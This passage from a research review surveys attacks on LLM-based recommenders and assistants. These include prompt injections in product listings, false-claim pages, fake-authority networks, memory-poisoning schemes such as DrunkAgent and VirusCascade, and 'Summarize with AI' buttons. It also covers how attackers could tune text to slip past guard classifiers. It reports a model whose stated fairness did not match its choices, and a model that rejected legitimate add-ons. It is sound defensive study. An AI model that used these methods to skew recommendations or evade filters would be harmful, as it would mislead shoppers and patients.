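Wang and colleagues say that their attackers write untrue descriptions to sell low-quality items. But they ask the LLM for keywords from popular products, which may or may not apply to the product on sale, and their instructions include nothing about truth or quality. The same method could promote an excellent product with an accurate description.

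Guan and colleagues study a seller whose program only deletes and reorders existing words, so the seller can't invent anything. They still call the result an attack because it fits the listing to the system's criteria. By that standard, a seller who moves the most informative phrase to the front of a title and crops the photo is an attacker, even if shoppers find the listing clearer. A seller limited to existing words could still mislead shoppers by deleting "refurbished" from a title.

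It seems more useful to ask whether the new text is true and informative to shoppers. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which examines how product claims sway LLMs, uses claims of increasing strength, such as the mild "Formulated with dermatologist input" and a much stronger one that mentions a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, a journal article and a 97% recommendation rate among dermatologists. Such claims are deceptive if false, no matter who reads them, but a good recommender *should* take them into account if they are true. A deliberate typo gives shoppers no information and works only because of a quirk in the model, so it is reasonable to call it an attack even though it is not a lie.

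The hardest cases are texts that are true and readable but worded in a way that the model scores more highly. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites evidence that LLM-based recommenders tend to favour AI-generated content, so a seller who uses an LLM just to tidy up a description could gain an unfair advantage by accident. Judging the seller's motives won't help much here, and the fault lies at least partly with the recommender. Two descriptions that contain the same facts should get roughly the same score. *PACT* (2026) applies this idea to news recommendation, where publishers can rewrite articles to get more readers, and uses consistent scores across different kinds of rewriting as a defence.

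## Can a web page steer an assistant's recommendations?

A single altered page or product listing can change what an assistant recommends, and in some tests it does so about half the time. Direct commands to the model work on some systems but backfire on others. False claims that look like ordinary evidence worked better in several recent tests, but most of those tests assumed the assistant would find the page.

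### From search to answer

For a request like the earlier one for waterproof running headphones, a typical assistant works in three stages:

1. A retriever compares the request with every document in the catalogue and keeps the best matches, say ten. Some retrievers look for shared words, and others compare vectors.
2. A reranker, often an LLM, reads the ten documents and puts them in a new order.
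3. The LLM that writes the answer reads the top five and recommends three products.

A prompt injection in a listing has to survive all three. The added text changes the document that the retriever scores, so an instruction that has nothing to do with headphones can make the listing a worse match and keep it from reaching either LLM. The chance of success is

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(top five | retrieved) × P(recommended | top five),

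where the vertical bar means "given". An attack that works 80% of the time once the final model reads it, but gets that far only 20% of the time, succeeds in 16% of cases. The middle stage can also help the attacker, because an injection may sway the reranker too.

### Seven attacks in a full pipeline

Earlier studies, which skipped the first two stages, reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest attacks. In May 2026, Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks with all three stages. They used Amazon product-search data, with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as both the reranker and the recommender. For each of 200 searches and each of two retrievers, every attack targeted the products that the reranker had placed sixth and tenth, which made 800 targets per attack. Only the top five products reach the final stage, so without an attack the model would not have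 recommended any of the targets.

The simplest attack adds the same instruction to every listing. TAP has an LLM write an instruction, checks where the product ranks and revises the wording. CORE also uses an LLM to revise its text, but the result looks more like content than a command. One version imitates a customer's review, and the other imitates a buying guide whose reasoning leads to the product. Only the remaining three attacks, SRP, RAF and STS, need full access to the model. These gradient-based attacks each add a string of about 30 tokens to the listing.

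The table covers products that started in tenth place and averages the results from the two retrievers. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which the final model received the ten products directly.

| Attack | Recommended, straight to the model | Retrieved | In the top five | Recommended, full pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed instruction | 11% | 59% | 21% | 15% |
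| TAP | 78% | 88% | 43% | 40% |
| CORE, review | 30% | 92% | 61% | 47% |
| CORE, buying guide | 31% | 95% | 68% | 54% |
| SRP | 1% | 77% | 5% | 1% |
| RAF | 2% | 77% | 4% | 2% |
| STS | 1% | 71% | 2% | 1% |

On average, about a fifth of the altered listings dropped out at retrieval. Those with the fixed instruction dropped out most often. They survived retrieval 59.3% of the time, so the instruction could not have succeeded more often than that, however persuasive it was. The reranker filtered out an even larger share, with only about a third of the surviving listings reaching the top five (0.593 × 0.35 × 0.72 ≈ 0.15).

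CORE's buying guides repeat the customer's request several times, which makes the listing a better match for that request. When Yin and colleagues skipped retrieval but kept the reranker, this attack succeeded about 50% of the time, slightly less often than in the full pipeline.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstate how well these attacks work. That is clearly true of TAP, whose success rate roughly halved, but the results for the other attacks are mixed. Both versions of CORE did better in the full pipeline than when tested directly on the model, apparently because the reranker moved their products up the list. The gradient-based attacks hardly worked even when tested directly on the model, so retrieval can't be the main reason they failed.

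Products that started in sixth place were easier to promote. CORE's buying guides got 70% of them recommended, and the fixed instruction 29%.

A real attacker would probably succeed less often than in these tests. CORE's text is written for one known search, but customers phrase the same request in many ways. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because it is vulnerable to this kind of attack. They also left out ratings, reviews and sales ranks, which a shop could use to keep a poor product off the list.

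### Can a filter catch the text?

A guard is a classifier that reads each document and flags likely injections. Yin and colleagues tried three existing guards, and even the best, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught only some of the attacks. They measured it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged documents that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the guard flags). Prompt Guard scored 95.6% on the fixed instruction but close to zero on TAP and both versions of CORE, the three attacks that worked best.

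They then trained Prompt Guard further on clean and altered listings from 104 searches. The paper's introduction reports an F1 of 97.3%, while the detailed results average 96.9%. Both figures are for test sets with equal numbers of clean and altered documents. With nine clean documents for each altered one, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the documents it flagged were clean.

As with RewriteDetection, a larger share of the guard's alarms would be false if attacks were rarer. The guard seems to flag about 3% of clean documents, so if one document in 100 contained an attack, roughly three in four alarms would be false.

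The same seven attacks appear in both the training and the test data, so the results show only that the guard recognises new examples of attacks it was trained on. Yin and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the guard. Such an attacker could have an LLM write many versions of a text, run them through a guard, discard the ones it flags and keep the most effective of the rest. Even if the platform's guard is secret, the attacker could use Meta's, which is public, or train a similar one on published attacks. Evading the guard might weaken the attack, though. Repeating the customer's request helps CORE get through retrieval, and if the guard detects CORE by that repetition, the attacker would have to repeat the request less.

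Some evidence suggests that commercial promoters change their style after their methods are exposed. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a network of accounts on Chinese content platforms that publishes paid articles aimed at AI assistants. In March 2026 a national television broadcast exposed the practice, using ranked lists of products as its example. On the network's main platform, ranked lists fell from 50% of paid articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles with a buyer's question as the title became more common. One bicycle brand's campaign switched within days to articles that called such rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. The timing suggests evasion but doesn't prove it, since clients may have started buying other kinds of articles.

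### When an injection backfires

Some models recommend a product less often when a document they read contains an instruction to recommend it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave several models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the two best products. Four of the documents were about the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product. Paeng edited one of these four to include an instruction to recommend the product, which made that document about 10% longer.

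Another version of the document had no instruction but used persuasion, such as an enthusiastic personal story and a false claim to expertise. A third version combined both approaches and was three times the original length. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds ranked in the top two.

| Model | Original documents | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Both, in a longer document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
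| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, but newer OpenAI models moved in the same direction. GPT-5.4 went from 24% to 82% when the document contained the instruction and was also three times as long. Paeng doesn't report a figure for the instruction alone on that model, so the extra text may explain part of the rise.

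The Claude models never refused to answer. When they dropped the Edifier earbuds, they filled the two places with other brands, mostly better-known ones.

The injection seems to have counted against the three untouched Edifier documents as well as the tampered one. To check whether Opus was simply ignoring the tampered document, Paeng replaced it with a review of another brand. With only the three untouched Edifier documents left, Opus recommended the earbuds 28% of the time. It never recommended them when the longer version of the tampered document was included, and did so 8% of the time when the injection was the instruction alone.

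The evidence is much weaker for Sonnet, which recommended the earbuds 8% of the time without the document, 8% with the instruction and 2% with the longer version. The gap between 8% and 2% is three trials out of 50.

Tampering with one document did not appear to make Opus discount everything it had read. When Paeng tampered with a document about Apple's earbuds instead, the rate for Edifier went from 54% to 46%, a change that could easily be chance. Paeng suggests that the model penalizes the whole brand, but acknowledges that it may be responding to the brand's name rather than to any representation of who made the product.

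### Turning the effect on a rival

If a clumsy injection hurts the product it praises, a seller could use one to hurt a competitor's product by planting it in a page about that product, without access to the competitor's own listing. Paeng's experiment comes close to testing this, because the text would be the same whoever wrote it. But the attacker would also have to get the page retrieved, which the experiment didn't test because Paeng put all 40 documents directly into the prompt.

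The attack also affected better-known brands less. With the longer version, Opus recommended Apple's earbuds 42% of the time, down from 76%. It recommended Samsung's 20% of the time, down from 34%, but that drop could be due to chance.

If an assistant marks down any brand that a manipulative page promotes, a company can hurt a competitor by writing such a page about it. The penalty is defensible when the brand wrote the page itself, and it might discourage manipulation, but the model usually can't tell who wrote the page.

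Paeng tried several changes to the system prompt, the platform's standing instructions to the model, to see whether they would restore fair treatment.

| Added to the system prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Specific warning about injections | 20% | 6% |
| Specific warning plus product criteria | 34% | 6% |
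| Product criteria only | 36% | 22% |
| A worked example | 0% | 2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 0% |
| A verdict on each document | 4% | 0% |
| *For comparison: no injection* | 54% | 26% |

The criteria were noise cancelling, battery life, audio codec, water resistance and price. They helped more than any warning, but they may not counteract the injection itself. The Edifier earbuds have competitive specifications, so the criteria might favour them anyway, and Paeng did not test the same prompt on clean documents.

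When the prompt asked for a verdict on each document, Opus identified the injection in every trial. In 96% of trials, it also wrote that it would ignore the injection and treat the product fairly. It then recommended the product in 4% of trials. A platform therefore can't take the model's explanation as proof that it judged the product on its merits.

Removing the tampered page before the model reads it may work better than any of these prompts. On Opus, that would leave the brand at about 28%. The brand would still lose the benefit of the page, which is a drawback if a stranger tampered with it.

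Paeng tested one product category in one language, with 50 or 100 trials per condition. Paeng attributes the effect to safety training, but Haiku, also a safety-trained Claude model, did not show it. The models differ in size and in other ways whose effects the experiment could not separate.

### Claims in place of commands

A seller who knows that commands may backfire can make false claims instead. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (July 2026) compared commands with false claims on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours in particular cities and saved the pages that Anthropic's search tools found. An LLM then edited a copy of one page, and the target model answered again from the same pages in the same order. The aim was to get a chosen business ranked first within 20 attempts.

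SIREN succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, each using one of 23 editing techniques. With the original pages, the chosen business never came first in 160 runs. A lucky answer could have ended some trials early, so Caville and colleagues ran each successful edit ten more times in fresh sessions. The business kept first place in 80.5% of these runs (93.6% with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet).

Claims added to the visible text, such as ready-made ranked lists, put the target in first place in 10 of 12 trials, while commands in the same position did so in only 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes recognised a command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from. It spotted false claims less consistently, since they look like normal web content.

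In one trial, the attacker learned from successive edits to link titles and image descriptions on a tour operator's own site. General boasts got the operator an honourable mention. Invented review figures, in the same style as its rivals' figures, moved it up to second place, with Sonnet clearly attributing them to the operator. Repeating the claim across many links removed the operator from the list. A more selective version then put it first, and Sonnet presented the invented figures as fact.

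Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could try repeatedly. Across all trials, the success rate rose from 9.7% after one attempt to 50% after 20. In the Sonnet trials that covered all 23 techniques, it rose from zero to 26%. An attacker could make these attempts privately on saved copies and publish only the version that worked.

The 50% figure is not a general success rate, because the trials cover only eight combinations of question and model, and the last 32 trials used techniques that had already done well. Caville and colleagues also did not test whether a live search would still select the edited page.

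### Which models resist?

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or more of the top search results with fake pages, then counted how often the answer recommended the attacker's chosen product or service. Like Caville and colleagues, they assumed the search would return the pages.

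| What the attacker plants | Average success across the 13 models |
| --- | --- |
| A hidden instruction | 0.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% |
| A false summary in the search results | 1.2% |
| A page from a fake authority | 14.2% |
| Three fake pages that agree | 24.8% |
| A fake authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, one fake page of the agreeing type succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three 77%. In a related test, repeating a single source made little difference. The model seems to have treated several sources as independent confirmation, although one person could have written them all.

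Across all the attacks, success rates ranged from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. The zero should be interpreted cautiously because the attacker had only one attempt with a prepared text. SIREN also scored zero on Sonnet 5 at the first attempt. The models and tasks differ, but a model that resists every prepared text may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

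A model that resists manipulation can also reject legitimate products. Chen and colleagues asked models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. Without any attack, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered the same questions sensibly, but when three fake pages agreed, it recommended an invented add-on in all 10 cases and supplied the command to install it.

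A system prompt that told the model to check its sources and watch for injections cut the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7.

### Instructions that borrow the user's own reasons

Commands may still work despite the 0.3% figure for hidden instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a personal assistant that knows the user's needs and past experience. A seller can add text only to its own product's content and knows nothing about the user. The seller writes instructions for the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the user needs and offer help with the next step. The assistant then adds the personal details from what it knows about the user.

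When GPT-5 was the assistant, this text raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral text about the same product.

The assistant had only three products to choose from, and the seller's product always met the user's basic requirements. Both conditions make the attack easier than promoting an unfamiliar brand among real search results. The instructions also describe things a good assistant does anyway, which may make them harder to recognise as an attack. But LLMs played the users, and real people may be harder to persuade.

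### What live assistants cite

The controlled studies don't establish whether planted pages reach the assistants people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on LLM shopping assistants uses questions written by researchers and tests developer interfaces rather than the consumer products.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents. The text was intended to obtain cryptocurrency payments, not to change recommendations.

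The paid network that Tang and colleagues traced is better evidence about recommendations. It had published about 466,000 promotional articles through 1,985 accounts. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, buyers' questions. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the relevant client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin cited the network most, largely through a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. The network was targeting these questions, so the percentages would presumably be lower for shopping questions in general.

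In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these lesser-known clients without the articles. Clients with more articles were not named more often. In the first set, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The pages may have influenced the answers, but a popular brand would also appear in more pages and more answers.

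Filters that check only the text would struggle to catch these articles, because each one reads like an ordinary buying guide. The accounts are easier to spot. On the network's main platform, the typical account had nine followers, and 68% of the accounts in the core group began with a paid article. Many posted about the same client in the same weeks. A platform could look for these patterns, much as conventional recommenders look for groups of fake raters. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* reports that Google's search-spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

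The March 2026 broadcast is the clearest sign that planted pages can change a live assistant's recommendations. It showed a commercial service getting major Chinese assistants to recommend a product as the best in its category within days. The product did not exist, so popularity cannot explain the result. But this single demonstration doesn't show how often the service would succeed against established brands.

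## What happens when the attack is stored in memory?

A planted page can influence an answer only if the assistant finds it when the customer asks. But if the assistant saves a claim from the page in its memory, the claim can keep affecting answers after the page is gone. In simulations, such attacks have put a product first in up to half of users' ten-item lists, though results vary widely between systems. There is good evidence that companies try to plant such memories in real assistants, but very little evidence about how often they succeed.

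### How a recommender agent remembers

The two main studies both attack versions of AgentCF, a research system from 2024 that keeps a written memory for every user and every item. A new item's memory usually contains just its title and category, and a new user's might say only that they enjoy listening to CDs. The system then works through each user's past choices:

1. An LLM reads the memories of the user and some items, predicts which item the user would choose and gives a reason.
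2. The system compares the prediction with the user's real choice.
3. The LLM rewrites the memories of the user and the item to fit what really happened.

Researchers call this process collaborative reflection. Hao and colleagues write it as

(Mᵤ′, Mᵢ′) = Φ(Mᵤ, Mᵢ, F),

where Mᵤ and Mᵢ are the memories of user u and item i, F is the feedback from the comparison, Φ is the LLM's rewriting step, and the primes mark the new versions. The LLM's parameters stay the same, so the system learns only by editing text.

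Suppose someone who loves guitar solos buys a rock album. The album's memory might now include a sentence about its appeal to people who love guitar solos, and the system will put this sentence in the prompt whenever it considers the album for anyone else. If the sentence is false, it can affect everyone who might see the album, whereas a false sentence in a user's memory affects only that user's recommendations. The LLM may also copy the sentence into a buyer's memory, and from there into the memories of other items.

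The agent in *The Like Trap* has a simpler memory, a list of the posts it liked most recently, so a bad entry drops off once the agent has liked enough newer posts. Its effect may last longer if it leads the agent to like more posts of the same kind. The study therefore compares agents told to favour posts like those in memory, agents told to avoid them, and agents given neither instruction.

### Does a planted claim last and spread?

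Hao and colleagues wrote four unusual phrases into the memory of one fake user of AgentCF. They ran the system for five rounds on the CD purchases of 100 real users and removed the fake user after the first round. By the fifth round, at least one of the phrases had appeared in the memories of 38% of the real users, compared with 2% in a run without the fake user.

Three rounds after a phrase first entered a user's memory, 79% of the users who could be followed that long still had one of the phrases. If each rewrite had independently kept the phrase 80% of the time, only about half would still have had one (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Some memories may be more likely than others to keep a phrase, or users who lose it may pick it up again from an item. The figure after four rounds, 82%, means little because it covers only about two users per run.

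The claim spread mainly to users with similar purchases. Among the 12 users who had bought something in common with the fake user, 34% ended up with a memory that matched the claim in meaning. The share was 26% among the 25 users one step further away and 7% among the other 63. These shares add up to about 15 of the 100 users, far fewer than the 38 whose memories had contained a planted phrase, and the study does not explain the gap. When the fake user made the same purchases without the planted claim, nobody adopted it, so the purchases alone can't explain the result.

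The researchers in this experiment wrote directly into a memory, which outside attackers cannot do. A seller, for example, has to get the system to write the attack there.

### Stopping the memory from changing

DrunkAgent, the attack by Yang and colleagues, uses the product description, which serves as the item's first memory. One part of the description promotes the product, and the other contains instructions meant to make the item's agent treat the memory update as finished and only repeat the promotional text. If this works, later purchases no longer change the memory.

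GPT-4 writes ten versions of the promotional part. A surrogate recommender scores each version by how likely that version is to get the product ranked above popular ones. The program keeps the best five, mixes pieces of the versions, has GPT-4 tidy up the mixtures and repeats the process up to 20 times.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on three versions of AgentCF, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The basic version reads the user's current memory. AgentRAG also retrieves relevant older preferences, and AgentSEQ also reads the memories of items the user chose before. For each of about 100 users per dataset, the system ranked the target item against nine random items. The table shows how often the target came first, before and after the attack.

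| System | CDs | Office products | Musical instruments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCF | 5% → 40% | 3% → 24% | 4% → 23% |
| AgentRAG | 5% → 31% | 5% → 18% | 2% → 13% |
| AgentSEQ | 4% → 49% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 14% |

A random order would put the target first 10% of the time, so the smallest of these results are only slightly better than chance. The attack also tended to put the target either first or outside the top three. On AgentCF, for example, the target CD came first for 40% of users but reached the top three for only 43%. A random order would put it in the top three 30% of the time, and DrunkAgent exceeded that only for CDs.

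In every test, the instructions stopped the memory from updating. Without them, the share of AgentCF users who saw the target CD in first place fell from 40% to 7%, close to the level before the attack. Ordinary updates therefore seem to remove much of the planted text, so a memory that keeps learning from real purchases may have some natural protection. The share also fell to 8% without the search for better wording.

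Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model paraphrase the descriptions as a defence. The attack still worked, and on office products it worked better than before. They conclude that state-of-the-art defences are ineffective, but paraphrasing is the only one they tested. A filter that looks for embedded instructions would have been a more obvious choice, because the attack partly consists of such instructions.

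DrunkAgent did much worse when Hao and colleagues retested it on GPT-4o-mini. They used lists of 100 candidates, so a random order would put the target in the top 20 for 20% of users. DrunkAgent put it there for 15% or less in 8 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, although the figure was 56% to 59% for musical instruments. The comparison may be unfair, because the retest may have left out the instructions that protect the planted text. Hao and colleagues put DrunkAgent's "trigger" in the description, and Yang and colleagues use that word for the promotional part alone.

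### Getting the system to write the claim itself

VirusCascade, the attack that Hao and colleagues designed, contains no commands. It gives the system an apparently good reason to recommend the product and relies on collaborative reflection to store and spread that reason:

1. The attacker picks ten best-sellers and has an LLM summarise why people like them.
2. The LLM rewrites the target's description to offer the same attractions, in ordinary product language.
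3. A few fake users choose some of the best-sellers and then the target, in an order that looks like a natural change of interest.
4. The system explains these choices to itself, writes the explanations into its memories and uses them when it recommends items to real users.

To choose the order in the third step, the program gives each move from item i to item j a cost,

c(i, j) = α d_sem(i, j) + (1 − α) d_beh(i → j),

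and looks for a cheap route to the target. Here d_sem measures how different the two items' descriptions are, and d_beh measures how odd it would look for a customer to go from one to the other. The weight α was 0.9 in the main tests, so similar descriptions counted for most.

The attacker controls five fake users for every 100 real ones, and each fake user makes at most six choices. The systems are again AgentCF, AgentRAG and AgentSEQ, now running on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the exposure rate, which here is the share of users whose top 20 of 100 candidates include the target.

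| System | CDs | Films and TV | Car products | Musical instruments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCF | 37% | 24% | 27% | 76% |
| AgentRAG | 55% | 38% | 35% | 79% |
| AgentSEQ | 47% | 30% | 55% | 87% |

VirusCascade beat all ten rival attacks in every combination. The study doesn't report exposure before the attack, so it is unclear how much VirusCascade raised it. The targets were little-known products and probably started below 20%, the rate expected by chance. On AgentCF, a crude attack in which fake users picked random items along with the target CD got it into only 7% of top-20 lists, far below VirusCascade's 37%. But VirusCascade's 24% for films is barely above chance. In the top ten, where chance is 10%, its exposure rates for CDs and films ranged from 7% to 18%.

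The systems were also weak recommenders even before the attack. On the CD data, they ranked the item the user chose next in the top 20 for only 25% to 27% of users. Systems that predict users' choices this poorly may be unusually easy to manipulate.

The new description and the fake users depend on each other. On AgentCF, exposure for CDs fell from 37% to 7% when the attack kept the original description, and to 13% when the fake users chose items at random. Item memories also helped the attack on CDs. When Hao and colleagues removed them and kept only the users' memories, average exposure across the three systems fell from 46% to 21% for CDs, but only from 31% to 29% for films.

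A larger number of real users is a bigger problem for the attacker. When there were 500 real users instead of 100, but still five fake ones, average exposure for CDs fell to 12%, which is below chance. The effect also faded, but did not vanish, over 20 rounds after the fake users stopped. Neither this study nor Yang and colleagues' tested an attack on a live shop, and Hao and colleagues describe the design as emerging.

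They tested four defences on the CD data. ONION removes words that look out of place, and Fraudar looks for suspicious groups of accounts. TrustRAG and A-MemGuard are designed to keep bad text from influencing the system through its memory.

| Defence | Average exposure under VirusCascade |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| Fraudar | 32% |
| A-MemGuard | 23% |
| ONION | 22% |
| TrustRAG | 14% |

Each defence also changes how the recommender works, so the comparison with the undefended systems is only approximate. Hao and colleagues stress that some exposure remains under all four defences, but with TrustRAG the target does worse than a random item would, and ordinary recommendations did not seem to suffer. These results are encouraging for defences that check text before it enters or leaves memory. But the attack was not designed to get past any of these defences, and a seller who knew about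 them might do better.

Human reviewers would probably miss most of VirusCascade's manipulated descriptions. Twenty people judged 22% of them to be manipulated, compared with 19% of the original descriptions.

### Attempts on real assistants

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found in everyday use are a much simpler attack. They instruct a person's own assistant directly, rather than through a product listing, to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source.

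The 50 prompts came from 31 companies. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, wrongly says there were over 50 companies. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. They came from 14 industries, including health and finance, where a biased answer could do more damage. Some prompts only instructed the assistant to cite the company's site in future, while the most aggressive were written to save whole passages of marketing copy in its memory.

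At least one assistant saved this kind of entry. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots from a Microsoft demonstration that used a made-up productivity site. After the click, the assistant's memory listed the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

The entry changes a recommendation only if someone clicks the link, the assistant saves the request, and the assistant later uses the entry in a way that changes its answer to a relevant question. Microsoft counted attempts, which varied in effect, and its report gives no number of clicks, saved entries or changed answers. Its figures therefore don't show how many people received worse advice. They also cover only links in email, so they don't measure how common the buttons are on the web.

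Some people in the search business think the alarm is excessive. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, points out that a saved entry affects only the person who clicked. Markee compares a visible prompt to a bookmark and says there is no evidence that the buttons directly increase how often assistants cite a site. On one food blog, readers used the buttons 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for summaries. Visits to the blog from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart. But the blog had also added summaries to its pages, and more people may have been using ChatGPT.

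The bookmark comparison works for a button labelled "Remember this site", but it is much less convincing when the label offers a summary and the prompt also asks the assistant to associate the site with expertise. One of Markee's examples of good practice does this. Markee says users can read and edit the prompt before running it, whereas Microsoft says the prompts it found ran automatically after the click, though both may be right about different assistants.

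Bruce Schneier, a security expert, took a similar view of the motive. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), he calls the practice optimisation for LLMs, comparable to search-engine optimisation, and expects it to become big business. A reader objected that it is closer to an attack in which one website makes a person's browser send a request to another site in that person's name. The reader's comparison describes the method better, because the assistant receives the company's request as if the user had written it.

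Later reports suggest the practice has continued. The web security company Reflectiz, in *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, found similar prompts on the sites of a security vendor and a company that sells consent-management software. Reflectiz has a commercial interest in the problem, but the prompts it published contain clear instructions for assistants to remember the companies.

Microsoft warns that an assistant could also pick up memory instructions hidden in a document, an email or a web page, so an attack might not need a click. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent saves hidden web text as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Many assistants may resist hidden instructions. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve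 AI Assistants*, only one of twelve obeyed an instruction hidden on a page, and three warned the user. But at least one of the others never fetched the page, and the test covered immediate answers rather than memory.

### Do the countermeasures work?

Microsoft protects its assistant, Copilot, in three main ways: it filters out known types of injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what the assistant has saved. It also monitors continuously for new attacks. There is little evidence that these measures work. Microsoft says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, but it doesn't say how many cases it tried or which protection was responsible.

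Prompt filtering works best on wording it has seen before. Microsoft suggests that companies checking their own email search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This should find the crude prompts in Microsoft's study, but it would also flag some harmless links and miss requests that express the same idea in other words.

Separating outside content from instructions should help more when the request comes from a web page or document than when it comes from a summary button, because the button puts the company's text in the box where the user normally types. The assistant would have to keep track of which prompts came from links. Two readers of Schneier's post suggested running such prompts in a session that can't change the assistant's memory. The user would still get the summary, but the company would get no lasting benefit. This seems a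 sensible default, since few people who ask for a summary also want to change their future recommendations.

Letting users inspect their stored memories helps after an attack, but the victim has to find and remove the planted entry. Copilot users can delete single entries or turn the feature off, but Microsoft writes that people who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it". The entry in Microsoft's demonstration looked like the user's own preference, so even someone who read the list might leave it there. Showing which link or page each entry came from would make planted entries easier to spot.

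Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant why it recommended something. This may reveal a planted source, but a reassuring answer proves little, as Paeng's experiment with wireless earbuds showed.

In a system like AgentCF, an item's memory belongs to the platform, so customers can't inspect it. Only the platform could check what the LLM writes there or restore an earlier version after an attack.

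Google's spam rules on AI answers offer limited help against a button that changes what ChatGPT or Copilot remembers about one person. The button works outside Google's search results, so the company that runs the assistant would have to stop it. Google calls the rules a clarification of existing policy, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

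## Why are health and finance treated as high-stakes cases?

Bad advice about a drug or a pension can do more serious harm than a bad film recommendation. Papers on attacks against LLM-empowered recommenders often name healthcare and finance as the settings that matter most, but most of their experiments use films, music and shopping. The evidence from health and finance comes mainly from separate studies of AI advisers. In simulations, attackers who could change what the model read often got it to give dangerous advice. There is no comparable evidence of real patients or investors coming to harm this way.

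### Medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and an LLM, 108 with an attack and 108 as controls. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per condition on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

In the attacked conversations, a program added instructions to the patient's request for treatment before the model received it. In the milder scenarios, the instructions used details of the patient's case to make a product seem sensible, while in the most dangerous ones they included invented research reviews or medical guidelines. The model then recommended a treatment, the patient asked whether it was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice.

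The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). It succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 30 of 36 conversations against Claude 3 Haiku.

| What the attacker wanted the model to recommend | Succeeded | Still recommended at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red ginseng, for example for diabetes or cancer | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
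| Oxycodone, an opioid, for coughs, headache or toothache | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Meperidine, for a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate during pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The opioid figure in the last column overstates the attack's effect, because 10 of the 36 control conversations also ended with a mildly inappropriate opioid recommendation.

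Lee and colleagues report success rates of 91.7% (33 of 36) for scenarios with extremely high potential harm and 93.3% (42 of 45) for high-harm scenarios. They seem to have swapped the two figures, because their list has five extremely harmful scenarios, which makes 45 attacked conversations, not 36. The two rates are so close that the correction hardly changes the result.

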